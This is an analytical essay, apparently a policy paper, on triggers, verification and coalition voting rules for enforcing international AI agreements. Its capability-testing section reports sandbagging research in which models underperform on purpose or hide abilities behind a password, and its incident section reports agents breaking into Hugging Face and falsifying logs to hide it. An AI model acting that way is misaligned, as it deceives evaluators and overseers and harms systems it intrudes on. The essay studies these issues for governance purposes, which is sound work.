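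In 1968, American officials negotiating the sale of fighter aircraft to Israel asked about its promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. They thought possessing a weapon would break the promise. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, suggested that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count as introduced. The sale went ahead with the disagreement unresolved.

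Altman collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a gray area, either an island lying between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. That fits the theory, but both governments may sincerely believe they own such land, so the ambiguity might have caused the dispute as well as giving one side a way to win it. Salami slicing of territory also seems to be rare. Only a handful of states since 1918 have taken land from a neighbour one slice after another. It may be more common with computation, because exceeding a limit by a few per cent is harder to see than soldiers crossing a border.

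A gap in a red line helps a violator only if the other side is reluctant to act. South Asian Voices' *Advancing Without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* applies Altman's ideas to the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir without openly using force. India attacked them as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan gave up its gains, partly under American pressure. Likewise, State X would benefit little from a loophole if the four routinely bombed suspicious warehouses.

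Clearer wording can deal with imprecision but helps less with the other weaknesses. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and recommends tripwires, citing West Berlin. He means military tripwires, and Reiter and Poast's doubts about small forces apply to them. He also warns that deploying a tripwire can itself provoke the other side.

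All of Altman's weaknesses help a violator escape. Even if the four removed them all, State X could still set off the trigger when it really is forecasting the weather, so they also have to consider how the trigger affects states that have done nothing wrong.

A more basic objection to relying on measurable lines is that they can distract from the other side's intentions. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that American debates about arms control have favoured tangible indicators, such as the size of arsenals or loopholes in treaties, over what the other side wanted. He thinks early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb repeated the mistake. On this view, the four could spend months arguing over whether State X had slightly exceeded the computation limit and neglect why it had hidden the run.

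The four can't inspect a motive, but they can make concealment a trigger. Suppose the agreement treats every undeclared group of more than a few dozen AI chips as a violation, whatever the chips are computing. The exact number is still arbitrary, but the difference between a declared site and an undeclared one is much clearer than the difference between a run 1% below the limit and one 1% above it. A hidden site would also be harder for State X to explain as a mistake than a run slightly over the limit.

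### Counting computation

The most developed trigger based on computation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a run takes. The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

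Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. They say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they prefer a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Companies have already released some models above this limit. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

They consider the limit practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. Some rough arithmetic shows that the limit itself is much easier to reach. Assume that a chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's B200 chip manages at half its rated speed in low-precision arithmetic. A hundred chips then need

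10²⁴ / (100 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. The table extends the same calculation to other limits, including one of 10²⁶ that is not in the draft.

| Size of run | Time with 100 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 years | 58 days |

With their servers and cooling, 100 chips might draw about 200 kilowatts, comparable to a large supermarket. Ten thousand would draw about 20 megawatts, enough for a small town. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to monitor than one of 10²⁴, because State X could not reach it in a reasonable time without a conspicuous building. The higher limit would also permit far more capable models. The lower limit, which Scher and colleagues chose, is safer if the parties comply but makes cheating harder to detect.

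Better algorithms add to the problem by letting developers get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose the amount needed halves every eight months. After sixteen months, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the scale of DeepSeek-R1. After two years, it would achieve what now takes eight times as much computation. To hold abilities constant, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make compliance steadily harder to check. After two years the limit would be an eighth of its original level, and 100 chips could reach it in about a week.

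Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit will be more capable by the time any agreement takes effect, "potentially much more". They would let the parties change the thresholds and would restrict research into better algorithms and anything that would undermine verification. The research ban deals with the cause of the limit's erosion. But the limit, which inspectors can check, would then depend on a ban that is mostly uncheckable, because a few people can work out a better algorithm in an ordinary office.

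The parties also have to agree on how to count computation. If State X uses one model to write a million practice problems and trains another on them, they have to decide whether both computations count. They also need a rule for whether computation used to improve an existing model counts against a new allowance or the original one. A large weather-prediction model could also cross the threshold, although it might be no threat to anyone. Lawyers and engineers can settle most of these problems in advance, which is a considerable advantage over a trigger that requires the parties to judge danger during a crisis.

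### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, which is closer to what people fear. The agreement might forbid any model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, or that can break into a well-defended computer network unaided. Evaluators would test the model on relevant tasks and compare its score with an agreed threshold. The agreement would therefore forbid a small model with a dangerous ability but allow a huge weather model.

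A model may do badly on a test because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software, and somebody else may later get much better results from it. So although a model that completes the task under fair conditions has the ability being tested, a model that fails may have it too.

State X could also train the model to fail. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that the leading models at the time could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects but well on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities until someone entered a password. An inspector without the password would see only the weaker version.

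A model might hold back on a test without anyone in State X wanting it to, but it would first have to notice that it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models do this, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. A model that notices a test won't necessarily hold back, and newer models may be better or worse at noticing. But inspectors who can't rule out that a model held back have another reason to distrust a low score.

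The test may also come too late, because evaluators usually test a model late in its training or afterwards, when State X may already have a copy. The four could ask to test at intervals during the run, but State X would have to disclose the run, and it might keep its best model for internal use and never submit it. The four would also have to decide whether to publish the test questions, since developers can train for published questions and State X can't check that secret ones are fair.

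Despite these problems, capability is the trigger endorsed by the largest group of governments. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, and its signatories tied their proposed UN meetings to capability thresholds. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), they also want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative.

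The text names no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate them later, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not propose slowing AI development outright, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A meeting is a suitable response to an uncertain test, since convening states by mistake does little harm. Access to the models is the larger obstacle. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, so the governments that asked for the tests mostly do not control the companies whose models evaluators would most need to see.

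### Waiting for an incident

Governments could instead respond to something an AI system has done. The communication channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is for incidents, but they published no threshold for using it. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

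Recent cases show that the choice of trigger affects which incidents count. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo's definition would cover this, while Chan's might not unless the damage was serious. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's definition would not cover that breach, because the portal is in neither the United States nor China.

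Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes an October report by security researchers that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some unintended web browsing but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. Two governments could disagree about whether this was an unauthorised intrusion or a faulty test.

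The American and Chinese governments were due to work out the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and the White House had yet to release its own account. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Reports from Shenzhen mention no agreed definition of an incident, and neither government seems to have published one since. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami,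 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a shared definition and a common system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that the world needed fast and accurate ways to report and classify incidents.

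A definition alone wouldn't make governments report anything. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to tell it about serious incidents. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". If reporting an incident also led to sanctions, a government would have a strong reason to hide it or avoid finding out about it. An incident is therefore a better trigger for consultation or an offer of help than for punishment. The agreement could reserve penalties for governments that knowingly conceal serious incidents.

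The three kinds of trigger compare as follows.

| Test | Training computation | Measured capability | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the forbidden act sets it off | Partly, since a large model may be harmless | Mostly, if the test is good | No, because outsiders and accidents can cause one |
| Others see it in time | Yes, if they know where the chips are | Often only after training | Only after something has gone wrong |
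| Hard to hide or fake | Large runs are hard to hide, small ones easier | Failure is easy to fake, success hard | Victims may notice, but may not identify the culprit |
| Everyone reads it the same way | Yes, with agreed counting rules | Only if they trust the test | Not without a shared definition |

An agreement can use more than one trigger. The parties could use the amount of computation to decide which training runs to monitor, tests to decide which of the resulting models need restrictions, and incidents to identify where both had failed.

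### Finding a hidden run

A computation limit works only to the extent that the parties know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, public information, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. These methods fail in different ways, and some are much closer to ready than others.

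| Method | What it can reveal | What it may miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production and sales | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began, and who uses them | Governments do some of this to enforce export controls |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large data centres | A few hundred chips in an ordinary building | Usable now for large sites |
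| Inspecting data centres | Whether chips are training new models or running existing ones | Sites that nobody has declared | Routine in nuclear arms control, but untried in an AI treaty |
| Security features and monitoring devices for chips | How much computation chips do, and of what kind | Chips without the equipment, or with a secret flaw | Mostly still in research |
| Intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Whatever the target hides well | Long established, but uneven and hard to share |
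| Interviews and whistleblowers | Forbidden research and false records | Loyal or frightened staff | No international programme for AI |

Tracking works best for new chips because only a few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track, and small errors in the records matter. If a country has a million chips and its records are 99% complete, 10,000 chips are unaccounted for. By the earlier arithmetic, these could reach the MIRI limit in 14 hours.

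The four also can't tell who is using a chip just by knowing where it is. A developer can rent computing power over the internet, so State X could do its run in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Experts told the Associated Press that this closed a loophole involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. An AI agreement would need data centres to identify their large customers, including those from countries that have signed.

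Power monitoring works for big sites but not small ones. The trigger imagined at the start, an undeclared site that draws a set amount of electricity for thirty days, can also fire too late. With 100 chips, State X needs 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thirty-day trigger leaves inspectors four weeks. With 200 chips, it needs only 29 days and finishes before the trigger can fire. The waiting period has to be shorter than the fastest run the hidden chips could complete, but shortening it would also produce more false alarms.

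At a declared site, inspectors can check how the chips were used as well as count them. Researchers have proposed that a developer save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with records of the data it used. Inspectors would then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training and see whether they got the same result. False records would be hard to produce, because if State X wanted to cover up another run, it would have to fake saved copies that matched the repeated training wherever inspectors chose to check. Inspectors would still need to know that they had found all the chips.

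Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly optimistic about what governments could eventually verify. They describe six largely independent approaches, which involve security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. But they say that important technical work remains, and they concentrate on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. That is the right scale for the most powerful models, but it is well above the hundred chips that could break the MIRI limit in two months.

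Below that scale, the four would have to rely more on intelligence and informants, which have an uneven record. Syria disguised a nuclear reactor in the desert so well that foreign governments identified it only shortly before Israel bombed it in September 2007. In 2003, American and British intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, but by then Israel had probably had the bomb for almost twenty years. An informant may be the only way to discover a small team with a forbidden algorithm, but the four can't count on one coming forward within 58 days.

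### Showing compliance without giving away secrets

Inspectors who can confirm that State X is obeying the limit may also learn how its best models work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. The country that is ahead has the most to lose from an inspection. Triolo sees the same problem in the incident channel between the United States and China, and told VOA that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning explains how an agent broke into a network, which may also help somebody repeat the attack.

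The location of a data centre is also sensitive, because once State X has declared its sites, the four know what to bomb. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to reveal cheating, but the more it reveals, the more it helps an enemy who wants to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this dilemma has prevented many agreements. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, so Iraq had some reason to be suspicious. In an AI agreement, the threat of a strike could make State X less willing to accept the inspections that would show when a strike was justified. The four might get better information by threatening something milder.

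One way to ease the conflict is to share only a yes-or-no result. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that could measure a nuclear weapon component and show inspectors only a green or red light for whether it met an agreed standard, because the measurements could reveal the weapon's design. Engineers produced working prototypes, but no treaty has used them on real warheads. A device attached to AI chips might similarly report only whether a run had stayed below the limit. Both sides would have to trust the device. State X would worry that it was sending out more than a yes or a no, and the four would worry that State X had tampered with it.

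Developers could also keep their records on their own premises and publish a daily digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records. If the four became suspicious months later, inspectors could visit and check the records against the published codes. State X would reveal almost nothing in an ordinary year, and it couldn't alter its records after an accusation without being detected. The fingerprint would not prove that the records were true when State X made them, so inspectors would still need to repeat parts of the training.

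The accusers also have secrets. If the four learned about State X's warehouse from an intercepted telephone call, they may be unable to show the evidence without losing the source. Inspections at short notice solve part of this problem. The four would name a building and ask to see inside, without explaining why they suspected it. If State X let them in, nobody would need to see the intelligence, and if it refused, the refusal could serve as the trigger. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right of this kind, but none used it in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

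## Who decides and who responds when a line is crossed

A refused inspection doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Up to now the four have acted almost as a single government, but each would have to judge the evidence about State X for itself and might hope that another would take on the burden of responding. So State X also has to consider how the four would decide together and who would carry out the decision.

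### Turning votes into a response

Aambø models a coalition that jointly owns a deterrent and uses it to retaliate if at least t of its n members vote to do so. After a real attack, each member votes to retaliate with probability p. If there was no attack, or someone else was responsible, that probability is q. Both probabilities reflect what a member thinks happened and how willing it is to act.

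If every member has the same p and q, and they judge independently, the chance of answering a real attack is

R = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The chance of answering a false one, F, comes from the same formula with q in place of p. A lower threshold raises both R and F, so a coalition that makes its threat more believable also makes mistakes more likely.

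Aambø tried seven ways of weighting the votes of four members in fourteen invented settings. Equal votes did best on average, scoring 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Letting one member decide did worst, at 0.719. Unequal votes sometimes did better than equal votes when the best judges had the most weight, but a coalition can't always tell in advance who the best judges will be.

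With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two out of four. R then averaged about 0.92 and F about 0.12, excluding one setting in which the members were nearly guessing. Such a coalition would deter an attacker unless the attacker stood to gain more than about 11.5 times what it stood to lose.

Aambø calls two votes out of four a majority, although the paper's formula for majority rule requires more than half, or three. When each member has a 0.75 chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack (p) and a 0.1 chance after a false alarm (q), a two-vote threshold gives the coalition a 0.949 chance of retaliating after a real attack (R) and a 0.052 chance after a false alarm (F). A three-vote threshold lowers these to 0.738 and 0.004. Aambø picks the threshold with the largest R − F, which treats a mistaken retaliation as no worse than a missed one. That is hard to accept for nuclear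 weapons, since an F of 0.12 would mean attacking an innocent state in about one of every eight votes on a false alarm.

### An example with five governments

Suppose another government joins the four, so that five now judge State X. Each has a 0.8 probability of voting to respond after a real breach and a 0.1 probability when there was none. The chance of at least four votes to respond after a real breach is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 0.737.

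| Votes needed | R (answers a real breach) | F (answers a false one) | R − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9997 | 0.41 | 0.590 |
| Two | 0.993 | 0.081 | 0.912 |
| Three | 0.942 | 0.009 | 0.934 |
| Four | 0.737 | 0.0005 | 0.737 |
| Five | 0.328 | 0.00001 | 0.328 |

If twenty false alarms came to a vote each year, a one-vote rule would produce about eight mistaken responses a year, a three-vote rule one every six years, and a four-vote rule about one a century. Eight mistaken responses a year would be a nuisance if they were requests for an explanation, but would probably end the agreement if they were embargoes. The five can therefore let one or two votes start a diplomatic response and require four or five for a military one.

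A threat can still deter when carrying it out requires many votes. In the earlier example, a strike deterred the grave breach if it was more than 20% likely. Even when the vote must be unanimous, a strike is 33% likely, which is enough.

Sanctions deter the minor breach only if R − F exceeds 0.4, which every rule in the table achieves except unanimity. To deter a breach, a mild response has to be more certain to follow it, which is another reason not to require unanimity for mild responses.

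However, governments that would readily vote for sanctions may hesitate to vote for bombing. If each voted for a strike with probability 0.5 after a real breach, a four-vote rule would give an R of only 0.19, just too little to deter the grave breach. A three-vote rule would give 0.5. The five would have to estimate their own reluctance before choosing a threshold, and State X would be estimating it too.

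### Voting rules in real agreements

Some treaties already make it easier to start an inspection than to take stronger action. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only with a three-quarters vote. Like snapback, this rule requires votes to prevent a response rather than to start one.

The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, is more cautious. At least 30 of the 51 members of its council must vote to approve an inspection. Most other substantive matters need a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that implements the treaty. The council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection, which would be quick enough to catch a forbidden run on a hundred hidden chips but not one on ten thousand.

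The Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among American states, has its members vote on how to respond. Its text, OAS's *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, lists responses ranging from recalling ambassadors to cutting economic ties to using armed force, all of which need a two-thirds vote. Every state must carry out the diplomatic and economic measures that the members approve, but none has to use force without its own consent. In a dispute between American states, those directly involved can't vote.

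In July 1964, members of the Organization of American States voted 15 to 4 to break off diplomatic relations and most trade with Cuba, which had supplied arms to guerrillas in Venezuela. Three of the four governments that voted against the measures complied with them anyway, but Mexico refused, and the vote couldn't compel it. By 1975 several members had restored relations with Cuba on their own, and the organisation voted to let each member decide for itself.

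Under a unanimity rule, any member can withhold its vote to win concessions. The European Union needs all its members to agree before it can impose sanctions. In May 2022, Hungary held up an embargo on Russian oil for about a month, until the others exempted its pipeline imports. State X could look for a similar holdout. If it persuaded one of the five to always vote no, R would fall from 0.942 to 0.819 under a three-vote rule, from 0.737 to 0.410 under a four-vote rule, and to zero under unanimity.

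The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would give its main decisions to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. The Council would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so it appears that either government could block an inspection of its own sites, although each would also monitor the other through its own intelligence.

Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run between the lower and upper computation thresholds, so one objection is enough to stop it. A one-vote rule is sensible here because a run that inspectors wrongly delay can start later. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

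When the evidence is ambiguous, the parties can begin with steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors request clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause in the use of particular chips, or a partial penalty. The five could require more votes for each successive step. State X would then have several chances to prove its innocence before enough governments had voted to harm it.

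### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures for R and F rest on the assumption that governments err independently of one another. Aambø makes the same assumption but admits that it is highly unlikely to hold in practice. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right.

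Secret ballots don't make judgements independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another may still vote alike because they have read the same evidence or learned the same way of interpreting it. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is common in courtrooms and expert panels. It would also be common in an AI agreement if all five governments relied on the same satellite photographs.

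Suppose 5% of innocent sites look exactly like guilty ones, as a large weather-forecasting centre might, so each government votes to respond to them with probability 0.8, as it would after a typical breach. Suppose also that State X hides 10% of its real breaches so well that each government votes to respond to them with probability only 0.1. If each government still votes to respond to 80% of real breaches and 10% of false ones overall, the results are as follows.

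| Votes needed | R, independent | R, shared evidence | F, independent | F, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9997 | 0.941 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.993 | 0.907 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Three | 0.942 | 0.887 | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Four | 0.737 | 0.796 | 0.0005 | 0.037 |
| Five | 0.328 | 0.469 | 0.00001 | 0.016 |

A four-vote rule now causes mistaken responses about eighty times as often, and a unanimity rule more than 1,600 times as often, even though no government has become a worse judge. Unanimity was supposed to protect an innocent state by requiring five separate mistakes, but now one misleading building can cause all five. A low threshold also catches fewer breaches than before, because a breach that is well hidden from one government is well hidden from the rest.

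Adding governments would not solve this. A coalition of a hundred that decided by majority vote would still respond to nearly all innocent sites that look guilty, so its F would be about 5%, the same as when three votes out of five are required.

The figures are also hard to correct by measuring how often two governments agree. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right.

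The Iraq war gives an example of a shared source. Much of the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. German intelligence officers had questioned him and passed his reports to the United States. Another government that repeated the claim would have appeared to confirm it independently while relying on the same source.

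The five governments could reduce the problem by using different kinds of evidence, such as satellite images for one and chip sales for another. They could also record their opinions before discussing the case. Discussion should still be allowed because it gives each government more information, even though it makes their judgements more alike. The vote that triggers a strike should perhaps count sources as well as governments, since five votes based on one intercepted telephone call are much weaker evidence than three based on separate discoveries.

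A government may also vote against its own judgement. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 how a unanimity rule can cause this. A doubtful government knows that its vote matters only if the other four have voted to respond. In the independent example, four such votes are 4,096 times as likely after a real breach as after a false one. Counting its own doubts lowers that only to about 910 times, so it may reasonably vote yes anyway. If all five governments reason this way, unanimity protects State X much less than the table implies.

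### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Once the five have decided to act, they may still hope to avoid the cost. Suppose an embargo on State X costs 6 in total, and two of them would each gain 4 from it. The structure of this example comes from the University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, and the numbers are invented.

| | Ally 2 joins | Ally 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ally 1 joins | Each gains 1 | Ally 1 loses 2, Ally 2 gains 4 |
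| Ally 1 stays out | Ally 1 gains 4, Ally 2 loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Each ally does better by staying out, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both joined. If the embargo were worth 8 to each, either would impose it alone rather than see nothing happen, but would still prefer the other to go first. State X could gain time while they argued.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why large members of an alliance tend to pay more than their share. Its model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys more. In the simplest version, this protects Little Atlantis so well that it buys none.

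NATO's budgets in 1964 roughly matched the theory. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, much of it for its own aims rather than the alliance's, because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* adds that uneven burdens depend heavily on bargaining, since a powerful state can press its allies to contribute more.

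Olson and Zeckhauser expected less free-riding in an all-out war or a time of exceptional danger. Britain, for instance, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. If governments believed that a forbidden training run threatened their survival, they might all contribute willingly to the response. They would probably argue more over how to share the work of responding to a late declaration of chips, where the danger is slight.

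States that vote for a response may not take part in it. In June 2011, the American defence secretary Robert Gates complained that every NATO member had voted for the air campaign in Libya, but fewer than half were taking part and fewer than a third had joined the strikes. If an AI agreement counted only votes, State X would therefore overestimate R.

The number of governments a response needs also matters. One well-armed country can bomb a data centre, but an embargo usually fails if an important supplier keeps selling. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members of the League of Nations agreed on sanctions, but they left out oil. The United States, which was not a member, increased its oil exports to Italy. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Italy conquered Ethiopia within months, and the League lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

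A response that seems mild can be harder to organise than a severe one. In the five-party example, suppose that each government carries out its part with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. If any one of them could carry out the strike alone, it is almost certain to happen. If all five sell something State X needs and the embargo works only when they all join, the chance that it works is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is below the 40% required to deter the minor breach.

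Conditional pledges can help. In the two-ally example, each could promise to join the embargo if the other did, since each prefers a gain of 1 to nothing. With five governments, the embargo might begin once four had passed the necessary laws. Requiring all five would prevent free-riding completely, but it would again let any one government block the embargo.

### Dividing the roles

The five can take on different roles. One could pledge military force, another could stop selling chips or cloud computing, and a small neutral country could supply inspectors. The governments that signed the September call for control of frontier AI could run tests or close their markets to a violator. Each party could then offer what it does well without having to promise what its voters would never accept.

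The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 divided its work this way. The United States provided most of the troops. Britain, France and several Arab states also sent forces, and Germany and Japan gave money. Allies covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion the war cost the United States. The states with money had a reason to pay and the United States had an army to send, so requiring equal contributions would probably have weakened the coalition.

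Iraq also tried to exploit the differences between its opponents. It fired missiles at Israel, which was not in the coalition, apparently hoping that Israel would retaliate and the Arab members would then leave. Israel held back under American pressure, and the coalition survived. State X could likewise look for the issue most likely to divide the five. For example, it might offer cheap minerals to the country responsible for sanctions while leaving the country with the bombers alone.

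Publishing each government's role makes it easier for State X to prevent a response, because it shows State X which governments to influence. If only one government has pledged to strike, and it would do so with probability 0.8, State X can concentrate on that government's elections, debts and fears. If any of the five governments could act, State X would have to influence all of them.

Dividing the work can also strain the coalition. A government that risks its pilots may resent one that only cancels some export licences, and a government with little to lose in a war may vote for it too easily. PoliSciData's *How Hierarchy and Strategic Fit Boost Alliance Efficiency*, a summary of research on military alliances, says that specialisation works best when allies have compatible aims and a clear hierarchy. An AI agreement between rivals such as the United States and China would have neither.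 The rivals would probably duplicate some inspection and intelligence work because they could not safely leave it to each other.

Export controls on chips show how a country's role can depend on what it makes. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. It then needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential machines, and both introduced their own controls in 2023. Their cooperation mattered more than that of many countries with larger armies, and neither had to threaten force.

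An agreement could name a substitute for some roles. If two governments each had an 80% chance of carrying out the strike, and decided independently, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would do so. A substitute is harder to find for the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines used to make the most advanced chips. If State X persuaded the Dutch government to let sales continue, no other member could take over that part of the embargo.

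## Graded responses in proposed AI agreements

No government has yet had to assign these roles in a real AI agreement, but several groups have drafted plans that do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which rival powers threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, recommends Plan A, in which the two countries slow down together and each can destroy the other's newer AI chips. Another plan would unite middle powers, countries that can't win an AI race, against anyone who tried to race.

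| Plan | Forbidden | Responses, mildest first | Military responses | Automatic responses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A bid for dominance through AI, above all fully automated AI research | Covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, wider hostilities | Physical attacks and wider hostilities | None | Any rival, alone |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored groups of chips, restricted research | Questions, inspection, sanctions, cyber operations, seizure of chips, armed attack | Seizure and attack | None | Any party, with a review afterwards |
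| Plan A | Very fast AI progress driven by automated research | Talks case by case, then destruction of chips added since the deal | Attacks on data centres, if kill switches are not used | None | The rival government |
| Middle-power coalition | Dangerous AI research outside a shared system of verification | Tighter export controls, targeted sanctions, embargo, complete economic isolation | Self-defence in extreme cases | Penalties meant to follow each breach predictably | All members together |

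Only the middle-power coalition would tie particular penalties to particular breaches, as the five imaginary states did.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, however, a state that feared a rival's AI system would act before the rival finished it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do this with or without an agreement, because a country with the only superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others.

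Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy to sabotage because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They say that MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, while more stable forms would add inspections and enforcement.

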